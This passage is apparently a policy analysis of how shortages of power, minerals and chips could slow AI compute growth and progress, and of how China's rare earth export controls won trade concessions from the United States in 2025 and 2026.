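Data centers' total electricity use still seems to be growing about as fast as expected. In 2025, the IEA projected that they would use about 945 terawatt-hours in 2030. In November 2026, it projected 1,000, about 6% more. Delays may have kept the new figure from being higher, but they have not been severe enough to lower the forecast.

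### Is power AI's real mineral problem?

In July, Amoah, Brown and colleagues (2026) argued in *AI’s Hidden Mineral Crisis* that power infrastructure, electrical equipment and processing capacity limit AI more than the minerals in its chips do. Most of the team works at the Payne Institute, a policy center at the Colorado School of Mines. A month earlier, they had published *Mineral demand from AI data centers* (2026), which models data centers' demand for 20 materials through 2035.

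According to Metal Radar, copper makes up 82 to 83% of the total weight in the model, and the grid uses 64% of that copper. Grid copper would therefore be about 53% of all the material, which strongly supports the claim that most of the metal goes into power equipment, though the exact share is uncertain. The model may include too little aluminum, because overhead lines are mostly aluminum, yet grid copper outweighs everything else combined.

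Copper's large share of the weight is also weak evidence that it limits AI, because data centers can outbid most other buyers for it. The team also found, more usefully, that the supply risk lies in processing particular forms of a mineral rather than in total mine output. Yttrium and grain-oriented steel both fit this pattern. Mines outside China produce yttrium ore, but hardly anyone outside China can separate it. American steelmakers have plenty of iron, but only one makes the steel for transformer cores.

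The article's subtitle makes the stronger claim that the next bottleneck "isn't chips", but both memory and TSMC's most advanced wafers were in short supply in 2026. If power had become the binding constraint for AI as a whole, chips would instead have piled up unused and their makers would have lost orders.

Power can still be the tighter limit for one company or one site. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in a podcast interview in late 2025 that the company had chips it could not plug in because it was short of buildings with power. Chips are easy to move, so a company can send its spare ones to another site or rent space from someone who has electricity. Microsoft can therefore have too many chips while the industry as a whole has too few. The industry-wide shortage would end if chip output grew faster than the supply of powered buildings, which could happen before the end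 of the decade because turbines are nearly sold out through 2030.

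## How a shortage would change the pace of AI progress

A shortage slows AI progress mainly by reducing the compute that developers can use. Because compute has been growing several-fold each year, a one-time loss of even a third delays progress by only months. A shortage that keeps slowing compute growth can delay progress by years, although better algorithms would probably make up for much of that.

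### From lost supply to lost time

Suppose that compute grows by a factor of g each year. A shock removes a fraction f of it, and growth then continues at the same rate from the lower level. After d years, compute has grown by a factor of g^d, so it is back where it was before the shock when (1 − f) × g^d = 1. Solving for d gives

delay in years = ln(1/(1 − f)) / ln(g)

where ln is the natural logarithm. At threefold growth, losing 10% of compute costs 0.105/1.099 = 0.096 years, or about five weeks. Every later level of compute also arrives five weeks late.

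The latest measured growth is a little slower. Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, published by Epoch AI, estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with roughly sixfold in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. Epoch AI sees weak signs of further slowing, but these could reflect a lull between chip generations.

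The total stock of AI compute has grown faster than sales, by about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Luke Emberson in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. Because the stock consists of past sales, it cannot keep growing faster than sales for long. Unless sales growth speeds up, growth of 2.5-fold a year is the better guide to the next few years.

| Compute lost | Delay at 2.5-fold growth | Delay at threefold growth |
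| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 6 weeks | 5 weeks |
| 30% | 4.7 months | 3.9 months |
| 50% | 9.1 months | 7.6 months |
| 90% | 2.5 years | 2.1 years |

These delays are permanent only if chip production also stays below its old path. If factories lose one batch of chips and then return to their original schedule, the loss matters less each year because the missing chips become a smaller share of the growing stock. If the stock triples each year, a 10% gap shrinks to about 3% after a year, and the delay falls from five weeks to less than two.

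A material shortage also affects only new chips, since those already in data centers keep running. If the stock of AI chips grows 3.3-fold a year, the chips added in one quarter make up about 26% of the stock at the end of that quarter. If the helium shutdown had reduced one quarter's AI chip production by a tenth, the stock would have been 2.6% smaller, which would have set its growth back by about eight days.

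### When the shortage lowers growth itself

A shortage of memory factories or gas turbines can last for years, leaving compute further behind its earlier trend each year. If compute grows by a factor of g each year, it takes ln(100)/ln(g) years to grow a hundredfold. That is 4.2 years at threefold growth and 6.6 years at twofold growth. At the latest rate of 2.5, it takes 5.0 years, so a fall to twofold growth would add 1.6 years.

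For a raw material to cause such a slowdown, its shortage would have to keep getting worse. If compute doubled each year instead of tripling, the world would have four times its original compute after two years instead of nine times, a shortfall of 56%. After four years, the shortfall would be 80%. By then, buyers would have had four years of high prices to push them to find substitutes, open recovery plants and outbid other industries. Slow factory construction is a more likely cause of a long slowdown than a lack of any element.

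### What better algorithms add

Developers also learn to get more from the same compute. If a new training method can match an old model with a third of the computation, it has the same effect as tripling the number of chips. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how fast this efficiency improves. They combined the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale. Next, they took three families of Meta's Llama models, each trained with one method at several sizes, to see how much capability rises with compute alone. The average relationship was

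capability = 0.168 × ln(training compute) + b

where b stands for the quality of the algorithms. Among frontier models, b rose by about 0.297 a year. Getting the same increase from compute alone would take e^(0.297/0.168), or about six times as much. Algorithmic progress was therefore worth a sixfold increase in compute each year.

At that rate, threefold annual growth in physical compute becomes eighteenfold growth in effective compute, and twofold growth becomes twelvefold. The same slowdown in chip supply then increases the time needed for a hundredfold gain in effective compute only from 1.6 to 1.9 years, or by 16%. Without algorithmic progress, the increase would be 58%.

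| Algorithmic progress per year | Hundredfold gain at threefold compute growth | At twofold compute growth | Delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 4.2 years | 6.6 years | 29 months |
| Fourfold | 1.9 years | 2.2 years | 4 months |
| Sixfold | 1.6 years | 1.9 years | 3 months |
| Twentyfold | 1.1 years | 1.2 years | 6 weeks |

The sixfold figure is very uncertain. Central estimates from the three Llama families are fourfold, fivefold and twentyfold, and the full range runs from no progress to fiftyfold. Ho and colleagues also estimate that capability would rise by about 0.3 units a year if training compute stopped growing, compared with 0.55 recently. On that estimate, an end to compute growth would cut the pace by a little less than half, as long as algorithms kept improving.

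### Would algorithms keep improving?

These figures all assume that a compute shortage would not affect algorithmic progress. In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of Anthropic, published data on the company's models that provide evidence for and against this assumption (Kaplan, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on his article, reports his view that algorithms have dominated recent gains. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations each. Kaplan thought that a company could stay at the frontier without exceeding 10^26 operations in any single training run.

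But he also called compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because companies need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning, in which models learn from rewards. A shortage might therefore slow progress more by cutting the number of experiments than by shrinking the largest training run.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model that puts a size on this effect. In it, software progress is proportional to

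(research labor)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

With half the compute and the same labor, progress would run at 73% of its normal speed. If research compute falls behind at the same rate as total compute, this effect raises the estimated time for a hundredfold gain in effective compute from 1.9 years to 2.1 when growth slows from threefold to twofold. The estimated delay doubles from three months to six.

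The delay could be even longer because AI systems now do some of the research labor, which also requires compute. If they did all of it, halving the compute would halve the speed of progress, and the hundredfold gain would take about 2.5 years. Automated research would make AI progress faster overall but also more sensitive to a chip shortage.

Estimates differ on how much AI already contributes to AI research. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, studied Anthropic's internal data for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR found capabilities advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI. Tadepalli puts AI's share below half, because a company whose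 researchers become more productive also has a strong incentive to buy them more compute.

METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. However, Anthropic removed the analysis of particular bottlenecks from the published version, along with most of the evidence METR found most informative. Outsiders therefore can't check how much a lack of compute would have slowed the work.

Some algorithms also need large amounts of compute to be useful. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example of a method that is 1.1 times as efficient as its predecessor in a small training run but four times as efficient in a run 100,000 times larger. If compute stopped growing, developers would get less from such methods, and estimates of algorithmic progress based on years of rapid compute growth would be too high.

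Davidson, who writes for the research group Forethought, expects this effect to be small because he thinks companies compare each new model with one trained months earlier, which leaves little time for compute to grow. In another invented example, new algorithms look about 3.3 times as efficient when the company also triples its compute, and 2.5 times as efficient when it holds compute fixed. He asks companies to publish the fixed-compute measurement, which would also show how much new algorithms would help in a shortage.

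His larger question is whether AI could keep speeding up its own development on fixed hardware. In the models he discusses, this depends on r, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs. If r is above 1, each improvement brings the next one sooner, and progress can accelerate sharply within a year of full automation. A shortage that began after that point would do little to slow AI. If r is below 1, progress on fixed hardware gradually fades, and a shortage would slow AI much more.

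### Forecasts that include physical limits

In *Compute at Scale* (July 2023), Pilz and Heim judged that world data center capacity was unlikely to grow by more than 40% a year, even if demand for AI exploded. They called this part of their study speculative. They drew on the pandemic, when aluminum arrived up to 40 weeks late and electrical equipment 40 to 50 weeks late. Experts told them that the number of different inputs had slowed construction more than a lack of any particular material. They expected chips to run short before the other equipment.

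AI computing has since grown much faster than 40% a year, but this does not refute the forecast, which covered all data centers. S&P Global's figures of 151 gigawatts in 2025 and about 20 gigawatts of new construction a year imply that total capacity is growing only 13% a year. AI computing was able to grow faster because it started as a small part of the industry and because newer chips do more computation per watt. The largest sites have also grown faster than the industry. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record power capacity of a single site has doubled every 10 months since mid-2024, or about 2.3-fold a year.

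This gap between AI and the rest of the industry can't last indefinitely. AI chips needed more than 10 gigawatts by January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. If this demand doubled every year, it would reach 160 gigawatts by January 2030. The IEA's projection of 1,000 terawatt-hours for all data centers in 2030 equals an average of 114 gigawatts. Even if AI chips drew only two-thirds of their rated power, they would use almost all of that average. Either AI's power use will grow more slowly than that, or the IEA's projection is too low.

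Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024) considered four limits on the size of a single training run: power, chip manufacturing, training data and the time needed to move data between chips. Raw materials were not among them. It concluded that a run of about 2 × 10^29 operations, roughly 10,000 times as many as OpenAI used to train GPT-4, would probably be feasible by 2030. Power and chip manufacturing were among the tighter limits.

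According to Epoch AI, the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 operations. Epoch estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, going from Grok 4 to the 2030 limit would take 3.7 years. Kaplan's figures suggest that companies may not attempt runs that large, since Anthropic has reached the frontier with much smaller ones.

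The chip supply data from 2026 give a shorter-term view. Memory and packaging were the main limits in 2025, when the four largest AI chip designers used only about 12% of the world's advanced logic dies, by Epoch AI's first estimate. If their use grew 2.5-fold a year and total output stayed constant, they would need all of these dies after about 2.3 years. Better chip designs and new factories would delay that point. Once they were using all the dies, AI compute could grow only as fast as factories expanded or designers got more from each wafer.

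### Would AI relieve material limits or reach them sooner?

AI could help by searching for substitute materials, interpreting geological surveys and adjusting the settings of a refinery or glass furnace to reduce waste. It has already saved some electricity. Pilz and Heim cite a 2016 project in which DeepMind used machine learning to cut the power used for cooling in Google's data centers by 40%. Cooling takes about 10 to 30% of a typical data center's power, so a similar cut elsewhere would save 4 to 12% of the total. Google's best sites now use as little as 5% for cooling and power conversion combined, so they have little left to save.

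Getting more work out of each chip has a larger effect. Jason Li estimated in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the capacity of the world's chips to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw compute grew only 2.6-fold. Each unit of compute therefore did about 1.8 times as much work as a year earlier, and that part of the gain required no additional gallium, copper or glass cloth.

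But efficiency doesn't necessarily reduce demand for materials. Jaime Sevilla's *Is a compute crunch coming?* found that demand for tokens, the pieces of text that models process, appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them. If AI companies can sell everything their chips produce, making each chip more useful gives them a reason to buy more chips.

Very fast growth could also turn a small share of world supply into a large one. At S&P Global's figure of 39 tons of copper per megawatt, building 20 gigawatts a year would use copper equal to 2.8% of world demand. If construction doubled every year and the copper supply stayed constant, data centers would need a quarter of the world's copper in just over three years. Halving the copper in each megawatt would postpone that by one year. The AI industry would have to find savings of that size every year or help raise supply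 just as quickly.

Nobody forecasts such rapid construction under present conditions, but an economy in which AI and robots did most of the work might achieve it. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) describes three stages. First, AI directs human workers, which could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Second, fully automated factories using existing technology could build copies of themselves about once a year. Third, microscopic machines could copy themselves within days or weeks.

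If factories doubled every year, their material needs would also roughly double unless designs changed. The world has plenty of iron, silicon and aluminum ore to begin with, but a new mine now often takes more than a decade to open. AI-run companies might shorten that time by surveying and digging faster. They could do less about permits, or about the energy needed to process poorer ores.

AI seems most likely to relieve shortages where know-how is the main limit. Makers of T-glass have the ingredients but struggle with yields, and better process control might raise output from existing furnaces. AI can do less for a refinery that discards gallium, which mostly needs equipment and a buyer. New substitutes will still need testing in real products, because a laser or chip package has to last for years. AI is therefore more likely to add to demand for scarce components over the next few years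 than to end the shortages.

### Who would be slowed?

A fall in world compute would not necessarily reduce the compute available to the largest AI companies. Epoch AI estimates that most AI compute probably does not go to the top laboratories, so Anthropic and OpenAI have been able to increase their compute faster than the world total by taking a larger share. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's compute spending is growing about threefold a year.

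Suppose the top laboratories planned to use 30% of world compute and a shock removed 10% of the total. If they still got all the compute they had planned to use, everyone else would lose 14% of theirs. Progress at the frontier might not slow at all, even though the delay formula, applied to world compute, would give a delay of five or six weeks. Startups, universities and ordinary businesses would wait longer or pay more for compute, much as smaller helium users did for helium in 2026.

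Cloud companies would decide who gets much of the available compute. At the end of 2025, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71% of the world's AI compute, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Several of them develop AI models or have invested in companies that do, so they may favor their own projects and partners over other customers. A large laboratory could also move its own compute from serving customers to research, though it would lose revenue.

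The largest companies will lose some of this protection as their share grows. If a laboratory started with a tenth of the world's compute, and its compute grew fourfold a year while the world's grew 2.5-fold, it would need all of the world's compute in just under five years, so its growth would have to slow well before then. Epoch AI expects that the top laboratories may hold a much larger share within a few years, which would tie their growth more closely to total chip production. Speeding up production would be hard, because the industry's capital spending is already approaching $1 trillion a year.

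A shortage that affects only some countries could leave even a leading company in those countries far behind. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data center in Horinger, in northern China, has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. A developer with 7% of a rival's compute would need 2.9 years to reach the rival's present level if its compute grew 2.5-fold a year. If its algorithms also improved sixfold a year, it would need about one year to match the rival's present effective compute.

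## What governments have gained by controlling materials

China has won some concessions by controlling materials, mostly delays or reversals of measures the United States had only recently introduced. Its controls have not made Japan change its position on Taiwan or stopped the United States from tightening its limits on AI chips. No government appears to have withheld a material to make another government limit AI under agreed rules.

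### When does withholding a material work?

In the classic account, *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), the economist Albert Hirschman argued that a country gains influence from trade because it can threaten to stop it. This influence grows with how much the partner country would lose and how long it would need to find other suppliers or learn to do without. Hirschman also pointed out that the partner's government faces pressure to keep the trade going from industries that depend on it.

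Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman updated the idea in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019). Many modern networks run through a few hubs, such as the banks that clear dollar payments. A state with legal authority over a hub can cut others off (the "chokepoint effect") or watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect"). China's export licences give it both powers, because the ministry can refuse a shipment and learns who needs it.

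Eugene Gholz and Llewelyn Hughes argue in *Market Structure and Economic Sanctions* (2021) that the harm from a cutoff depends on the market, particularly how much of the supply the sanctioning government controls, how much of the demand comes from the target, and how easily the target can adjust. They tested this argument on a case that should have favored the sanctioning government.

### Japan in 2010

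In September 2010, a Chinese trawler collided with Japanese coast guard ships near the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims. Japan detained the captain, and Chinese shipments of rare earths to Japan then stalled. Rare earths are 17 metals used in strong magnets, lamps, polishing powders and many other products. China supplied nearly all of them, and Japan was a leading buyer.

Japan released the captain on September 24, a day after the newspaper *Nihon Keizai Shimbun* reported the stoppage. Few factories could have run short by then, so if the stoppage influenced the decision, it did so mainly through fear of shortages. China had also detained four Japanese men and cut off high-level contacts, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of the rare earth stoppage.

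Gholz and Hughes found that Japan adjusted well enough to avoid most of the harm. Rare earths were normally traded in such small amounts that one modest ship carrying some smuggled material could cover much of Japan's demand. Magnet makers learned to use less dysprosium, a rare earth that keeps magnets strong when hot. Japanese investors later rescued Lynas, an Australian mining company that became the main alternative supplier. Stockpiles helped less at first than they could have. Santoku, a Japanese rare earth company, had a year's supply of magnet waste to recycle, but its customers asked it to build up a second year's supply instead of using the first.

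China denied imposing an embargo, and the political scientist Iain Johnston doubted that one took place, because Japanese customs data showed no clear drop across ports. Gholz and Hughes believe there was an embargo, partly because Japanese officials and a reporter told them about a central order that Chinese customs houses carried out unevenly. They accept that it may have failed because China never fully committed to it. China ended the halt when the captain returned, but Japan still controls the islands.

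In 2010 China also tightened its limits on rare earth exports to the rest of the world. *Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains* (Alfaro, Fadinger and colleagues, 2025) found that prices outside China rose to between 10 and 45 times their earlier level and stayed high for about five years. It also compared industries that depend heavily on rare earths with others in the same country, before and after 2010, and found that the dependent industries outside China produced a surge of patents for using rare earths more efficiently or replacing them.

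Their exports also grew faster. For each additional standard deviation of dependence on rare earths, annual export growth was 0.35 percentage points higher between 2010 and 2018 than in the previous eight years. Over eight years, that adds up to about 3% more exports. The restrictions therefore seem to have helped some of the foreign industries that would have been expected to suffer from them.

In the team's economic model, the restrictions bring China large gains and cause considerable losses elsewhere if technology stays the same. If companies can invent ways to save rare earths, the losses elsewhere almost disappear. The second result depends on assumptions about how inventors respond to prices, but both results fit what happened in Japan. They suggest that a supplier has the most power in the first months or years, before its customers have had time to redesign their products.

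### What has changed since 2010

China's share of rare earth mining has fallen from nearly all of it to about 60%, but it still does about 90% of the processing, including almost all processing of heavy rare earths such as dysprosium and yttrium. Much of the ore still has to pass through Chinese plants, so new mines outside China have reduced its power less than the drop in its mining share suggests.

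In 2010, China relied on quotas and an unofficial slowdown. It passed an export control law in 2020 and has built a licensing system that records the final user of each shipment. A buyer can still get material through another country, as the antimony trade showed, but Chinese sellers risk losing their licences.

The legal remedy is also weaker now. The United States challenged China's restrictions at the World Trade Organization in 2012 and won, and China dropped its quotas in 2015. The organization's appeals body stopped working in December 2019, so a country that loses a case can now block the result by appealing. China also presents its current controls as security measures, which trade law restricts less than economic ones.

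### Magnets for chips in 2025

On April 4, 2025, two days after President Donald Trump announced tariffs on most of the world, China began requiring licences to export seven rare earths and magnets containing them. Shipments nearly stopped while companies waited for licences. Ford closed its Chicago plant for a week in May because it was short of magnets.

The two countries agreed in Geneva that month to lower their tariffs, but the magnets were slow to arrive. The United States responded by restricting exports to China of chip design software, jet engine parts and ethane, a gas that Chinese plastics makers buy almost entirely from America. In June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Bloomberg News that once China delivered rare earths, "we'll take down our countermeasures" (Dlouhy, Leinz and Mathieu, 2025). The United States lifted the restrictions in early July.

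Later that month, the US government also agreed to let Nvidia resume sales of the H20, a weakened AI chip whose sale it had blocked in April. Lutnick told Reuters that "we put that in the trade deal with the magnets", according to Malay Mail (2025). This is the clearest statement by any official that control of a material changed a government's policy on AI chips.

Minerals were probably not the only reason for the reversal. Nvidia had expected the restriction to cost it $15 billion in revenue, and its chief executive had met Trump days before the reversal. Fortune (2025) judged that Chinese pressure likely played a role, but also quoted Lutnick saying the United States should sell China enough chips to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to keep Huawei from setting the world's standard.

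The concession was also worth less than it first appeared, because China discouraged its companies from buying H20s. Nvidia sold only about $50 million of them in the quarter that ended in October 2025. Divyansh Kaushik, an AI expert at an advisory firm, had warned that a million H20s could greatly narrow the American lead.

### Announcement No. 61

On September 30, 2025, the United States published its Affiliates Rule, which extended export restrictions on listed companies to any business they own at least half of. Many more Chinese companies needed American licences as a result. Nine days later, China announced its broadest rare earth controls yet.

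The most far-reaching measure was the Chinese Ministry of Commerce's Announcement No. 61, translated by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, as *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025). It required companies outside mainland China to get Beijing's permission before selling each other magnets or sputtering targets that contain any of seven rare earths, or parts made from those magnets. Chip factories coat wafers with atoms from sputtering targets, which are slabs of metal.

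A foreign-made product needed a permit if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of its value. The equivalent threshold for American content in American rules is usually 25%, or 250 times as high. A listed product needed a permit regardless of its rare earth share if its maker combined Chinese rare earths with Chinese mining, refining, magnet-making or recycling technology.

Suppose a Japanese company makes a $100 motor that contains 50 cents' worth of Chinese dysprosium. The company would need a permit to ship the motor to the United States, because dysprosium makes up 0.5% of its value. If an equipment maker then puts the motor into a $10 million machine with no other rare earths, the rare earth share falls to 0.000005%, far below the threshold. Even in a car, rare earths account for only about 0.05% of the cost, according to IEA figures. The rule would mostly have applied to makers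 of parts, although machine makers would also have been affected if they could not get those parts.

The ministry said it would in principle refuse permits for military uses. It would decide case by case on exports for making or developing the following:

- logic chips at 14 nanometers or below, and memory chips with 256 or more layers
- equipment and materials for producing those chips
- AI with potential military uses

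All leading AI processors are made on process nodes well below 14 nanometers. The memory clause fit AI less well, because only the flash memory used for storage has hundreds of layers, while an HBM stack has 8 to 16. The AI clause was vague, since almost any capable general-purpose model has potential military uses. The notice counted Taiwan, where TSMC is based, as foreign.

Sellers would also have had to declare to each buyer what percentage of a product's value came from controlled Chinese rare earths. Together with the permit applications, these declarations could have helped China map much of the foreign supply chain, which is the panopticon effect that Farrell and Newman describe.

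The rules for foreign-made goods were due to take effect on December 1, 2025, but China suspended them in November. The only part that took effect covered Chinese-made goods that foreign companies re-export, and it was in force for about a month.

### The truce and its extension

Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff the day after the announcement. He and China's president, Xi Jinping, reached a truce in South Korea on October 30. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025), China's main commitments on minerals were to suspend the October controls and to issue general licences for rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite. The *Fact Sheet* calls those licences the "de facto removal" of controls that China had imposed since 2023.

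That description was too optimistic, because China kept its April 2025 licensing system for seven rare earths, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). The suspension covered only the five rare earths that China had added in October and some technology, equipment and battery materials. In November 2026, rare earth shipments were still far below their level before the trade war escalated, according to AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026).

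Trump and Xi extended the truce in September 2026, when Xi visited Washington. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports that on November 9, China extended its suspension to January 10, 2027, without giving details. Makhana Mornings' *China extends a limited export-control pause to January 10* (2026) lists six notices covered by the suspension, including No. 61. The licensing rules for gallium, germanium and indium phosphide were never part of this package.

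A two-month extension leaves the threat in place. Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese foreign ministry official, told Reuters that China had learned to keep its promises step by step instead of all at once. China therefore still has something to withhold if the United States introduces new restrictions.

### Which American concessions did minerals buy?

| American step | Date | Link to minerals |
| --- | --- | --- |
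| Lifted limits on ethane, chip design software and jet engine parts | July 2025 | Lutnick tied it to rare earth deliveries |
| Allowed Nvidia H20 sales | July 2025 | Lutnick tied it to the magnet deal |
| Suspended the Affiliates Rule | November 2025 | Bessent tied it to China's suspension |
| Cut tariffs on Chinese goods by 10 percentage points | November 2025 | Part of the same deal, but officially about fentanyl |
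| Suspended measures against Chinese shipping | November 2025 | Part of the same deal, matched by Chinese steps on shipping |
| Allowed sales of Nvidia's stronger H200 chip | December 2025 | None stated |

The best-documented exchange involved the Affiliates Rule. Bessent said at the time that the United States was suspending it in return for China's suspension of the new rare earth licences. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the American suspension to January 10, 2027, when China's also ends. Ma (2026) reported in *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures* that the extensions came three days after a video call between the two sides.

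The White House's list of terms for the November 2025 deal included no American concession on AI chip exports. Five weeks later, Trump approved H200 sales in exchange for 25% of the revenue, citing national security and American jobs. The truce may have made the decision easier, but the timing alone is weak evidence of that.

The concessions that officials tied to minerals all reversed recent measures. The H20 restriction was three months old and the Affiliates Rule about six weeks old. The broader limits on China's access to advanced AI chips, which date from 2022, stayed in place. A government can drop a new rule more easily than an established policy, because fewer companies have adjusted to it and fewer politicians have defended it.

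In November 2026, the United States went further and began requiring licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, according to *What's at stake for Trump and Xi in Shenzhen* (Ganglani, 2026). The new rule also covers data centers that offer Chinese clients large amounts of computing power. It took effect on the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, less than two months before the truce was due to expire. The threat of losing rare earths evidently did not prevent it.

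Dan Wang of the consultancy Eurasia Group took a more favorable view of China's position, telling Reuters that China had gained strategic space on Taiwan and an easing of the technology embargo, while the United States had gained nothing strategically. Her claim about China's gains fits the events of 2025 better than those of late 2026. Her claim about the United States is slightly overstated, since American factories did get more magnets than they had in May 2025.

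### How China explains its controls

The stated purpose of Announcement No. 61 is to safeguard "national security and national interests". In October 2025, the ministry added that rare earths have military uses. It said that its controls were not a ban and that it would approve civilian exports that met the rules. It blamed the United States for introducing new restrictions after trade talks in September. Zhou Mi, a researcher at an institute under the ministry, told Global Times that the controls protect China's security and help prevent instability abroad.

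These reasons fit China's refusal to grant permits to military users. They do not explain why it suspended the new controls in return for American concessions, since the metals were still just as useful in weapons. The United States likewise described its chip restrictions as a matter of national security and then included the H20 chip in a trade deal.

### A second test against Japan

In November 2025, Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, said that a Chinese blockade of Taiwan could justify a Japanese military response. China soon began slowing mineral exports to Japan, according to *Xi pressures Takaichi by throttling key China mineral exports to Japan* (The Straits Times, 2026). In January 2026, China announced further restrictions without specifying which goods they covered (Chavez, *Japan decries Chinese export restrictions that could cripple defenses*, 2026). China's foreign ministry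 says the aim is to prevent Japan's "remilitarization" and keep the country from acquiring nuclear weapons (Global Times, *Export controls on Japan aim to prevent 'remilitarization,' nuclear ambitions*, 2026).

Japan had spent 15 years preparing for this and had cut China's share of its rare earth imports from about 90% to about 60%, but much of that progress was in the more common light rare earths. In the first half of 2026, Japan imported 13 tons of dysprosium materials, 82% less than a year earlier, and in four of the six months none came from China (Global Times' *Japan's H1 dysprosium raw mineral imports plunge 82%, underscoring reliance on China* (2026)).

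The economic damage has not produced a political concession. *Few signs of thaw in Japan-China relations* (Johnson and Yoshida, 2026) reports that the two governments were still at odds a year after Takaichi's remarks. In October, Japan reportedly asked the United States to help persuade China to ease the controls, so they were clearly putting pressure on Japan. But changing its position on Taiwan would be a far larger concession for Japan's government than suspending a trade rule was for the United States.

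China's controls have not yet driven away much of its Japanese business either. In a PwC Japan survey in October 2026, 49% of companies planned to keep their existing Chinese operations, up from 39% a year earlier. The share considering moving production or purchasing fell from 26% to 23%.

### Alliances, stockpiles and new refineries

Other governments have responded to the controls by paying for alternatives. In June 2026, the G7 pledged to reduce reliance on any single country for rare earths by 2030. The larger projects have more definite sums and dates than this pledge.

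| Project | Announced | Money | Planned result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MP Materials, United States | July 2025 | $400 million government investment and a ten-year price floor | 10,000 tons of magnets a year, with a new plant starting in 2028 |
| Alcoa gallium plant, Australia | October 2025 | Joint American, Australian and Japanese funding | 100 tons a year |
| Korea Zinc smelter, Tennessee | December 2025 | $7.4 billion | Zinc and by-products including gallium and germanium, from 2029 |
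| RESourceEU, European Union | December 2025 | €3 billion | New supply projects and joint stockpiling |
| Project Vault, United States | February 2026 | About $12 billion, including a $10 billion government loan | Stockpile for civilian manufacturers |

The price floor protects MP Materials from cheap Chinese competition, which drove earlier gallium producers out of business. The American government guarantees the company $110 per kilogram for neodymium-praseodymium, the main rare earth material in magnets. When the market price is $60, roughly its level when the deal was signed, the government pays the remaining $50, or $50 million for every 1,000 tons. Taxpayers, rather than the company, therefore bear the loss when competitors cut their prices.

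The gallium plant is small by mining standards, but 100 tons is about 11% of the world's 2025 output and nearly two-thirds of China's net exports in 2022. If it reaches full production, this one plant could therefore remove much of China's power over foreign gallium buyers.

Project Vault's $12 billion would pay for about 23 years of the world's gallium output at 2025 prices, but China can refuse licences for unusually large orders. The fund will therefore be more useful for materials that several countries produce.

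The United States launched Pax Silica in December 2025 as a partnership to secure the AI supply chain from minerals to data centers. Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain, Israel and Australia were among the first to sign its declaration, and Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and India joined early in 2026. The declaration is not binding and sets no production targets. But the partnership's members make most of the world's high-bandwidth memory, T-glass and insulating film, so together they control several chokepoints that matter more to AI chip output than gallium does.

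### Does using the leverage wear it out?

After the 2010 dispute, China's power weakened while prices were high and partly recovered once they fell. Customers found ways to use less, new mines opened and Japan bought from more countries. But when China relaxed its limits and prices fell, the new producers struggled. Molycorp, which had reopened the main American mine, went bankrupt in 2015. In 2025, China could still stop car factories by withholding magnets.

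Price floors could prevent a repeat as long as governments keep paying for them through years of cheap Chinese supply, but they do not speed up construction. Most of the new refining and magnet capacity should arrive between 2028 and 2030, and new plants usually take time to reach full output. China has also banned exports of its rare earth separation technology since 2023, so foreign companies have to develop their own or hire people who know the process. China will probably keep most of its power over heavy rare earths until at least 2028 and lose it gradually after that.

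Governments lose this leverage faster when they use it often. One brief halt in Chinese exports in 2010 led Japan to spend years diversifying its suppliers. Since 2023, China has restricted one material after another, and its two-month extensions give buyers another reason to sign contracts with more expensive producers elsewhere. American chip controls create the same incentive in China, where they have increased demand for Huawei's processors.

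### Has any government used materials to limit AI?

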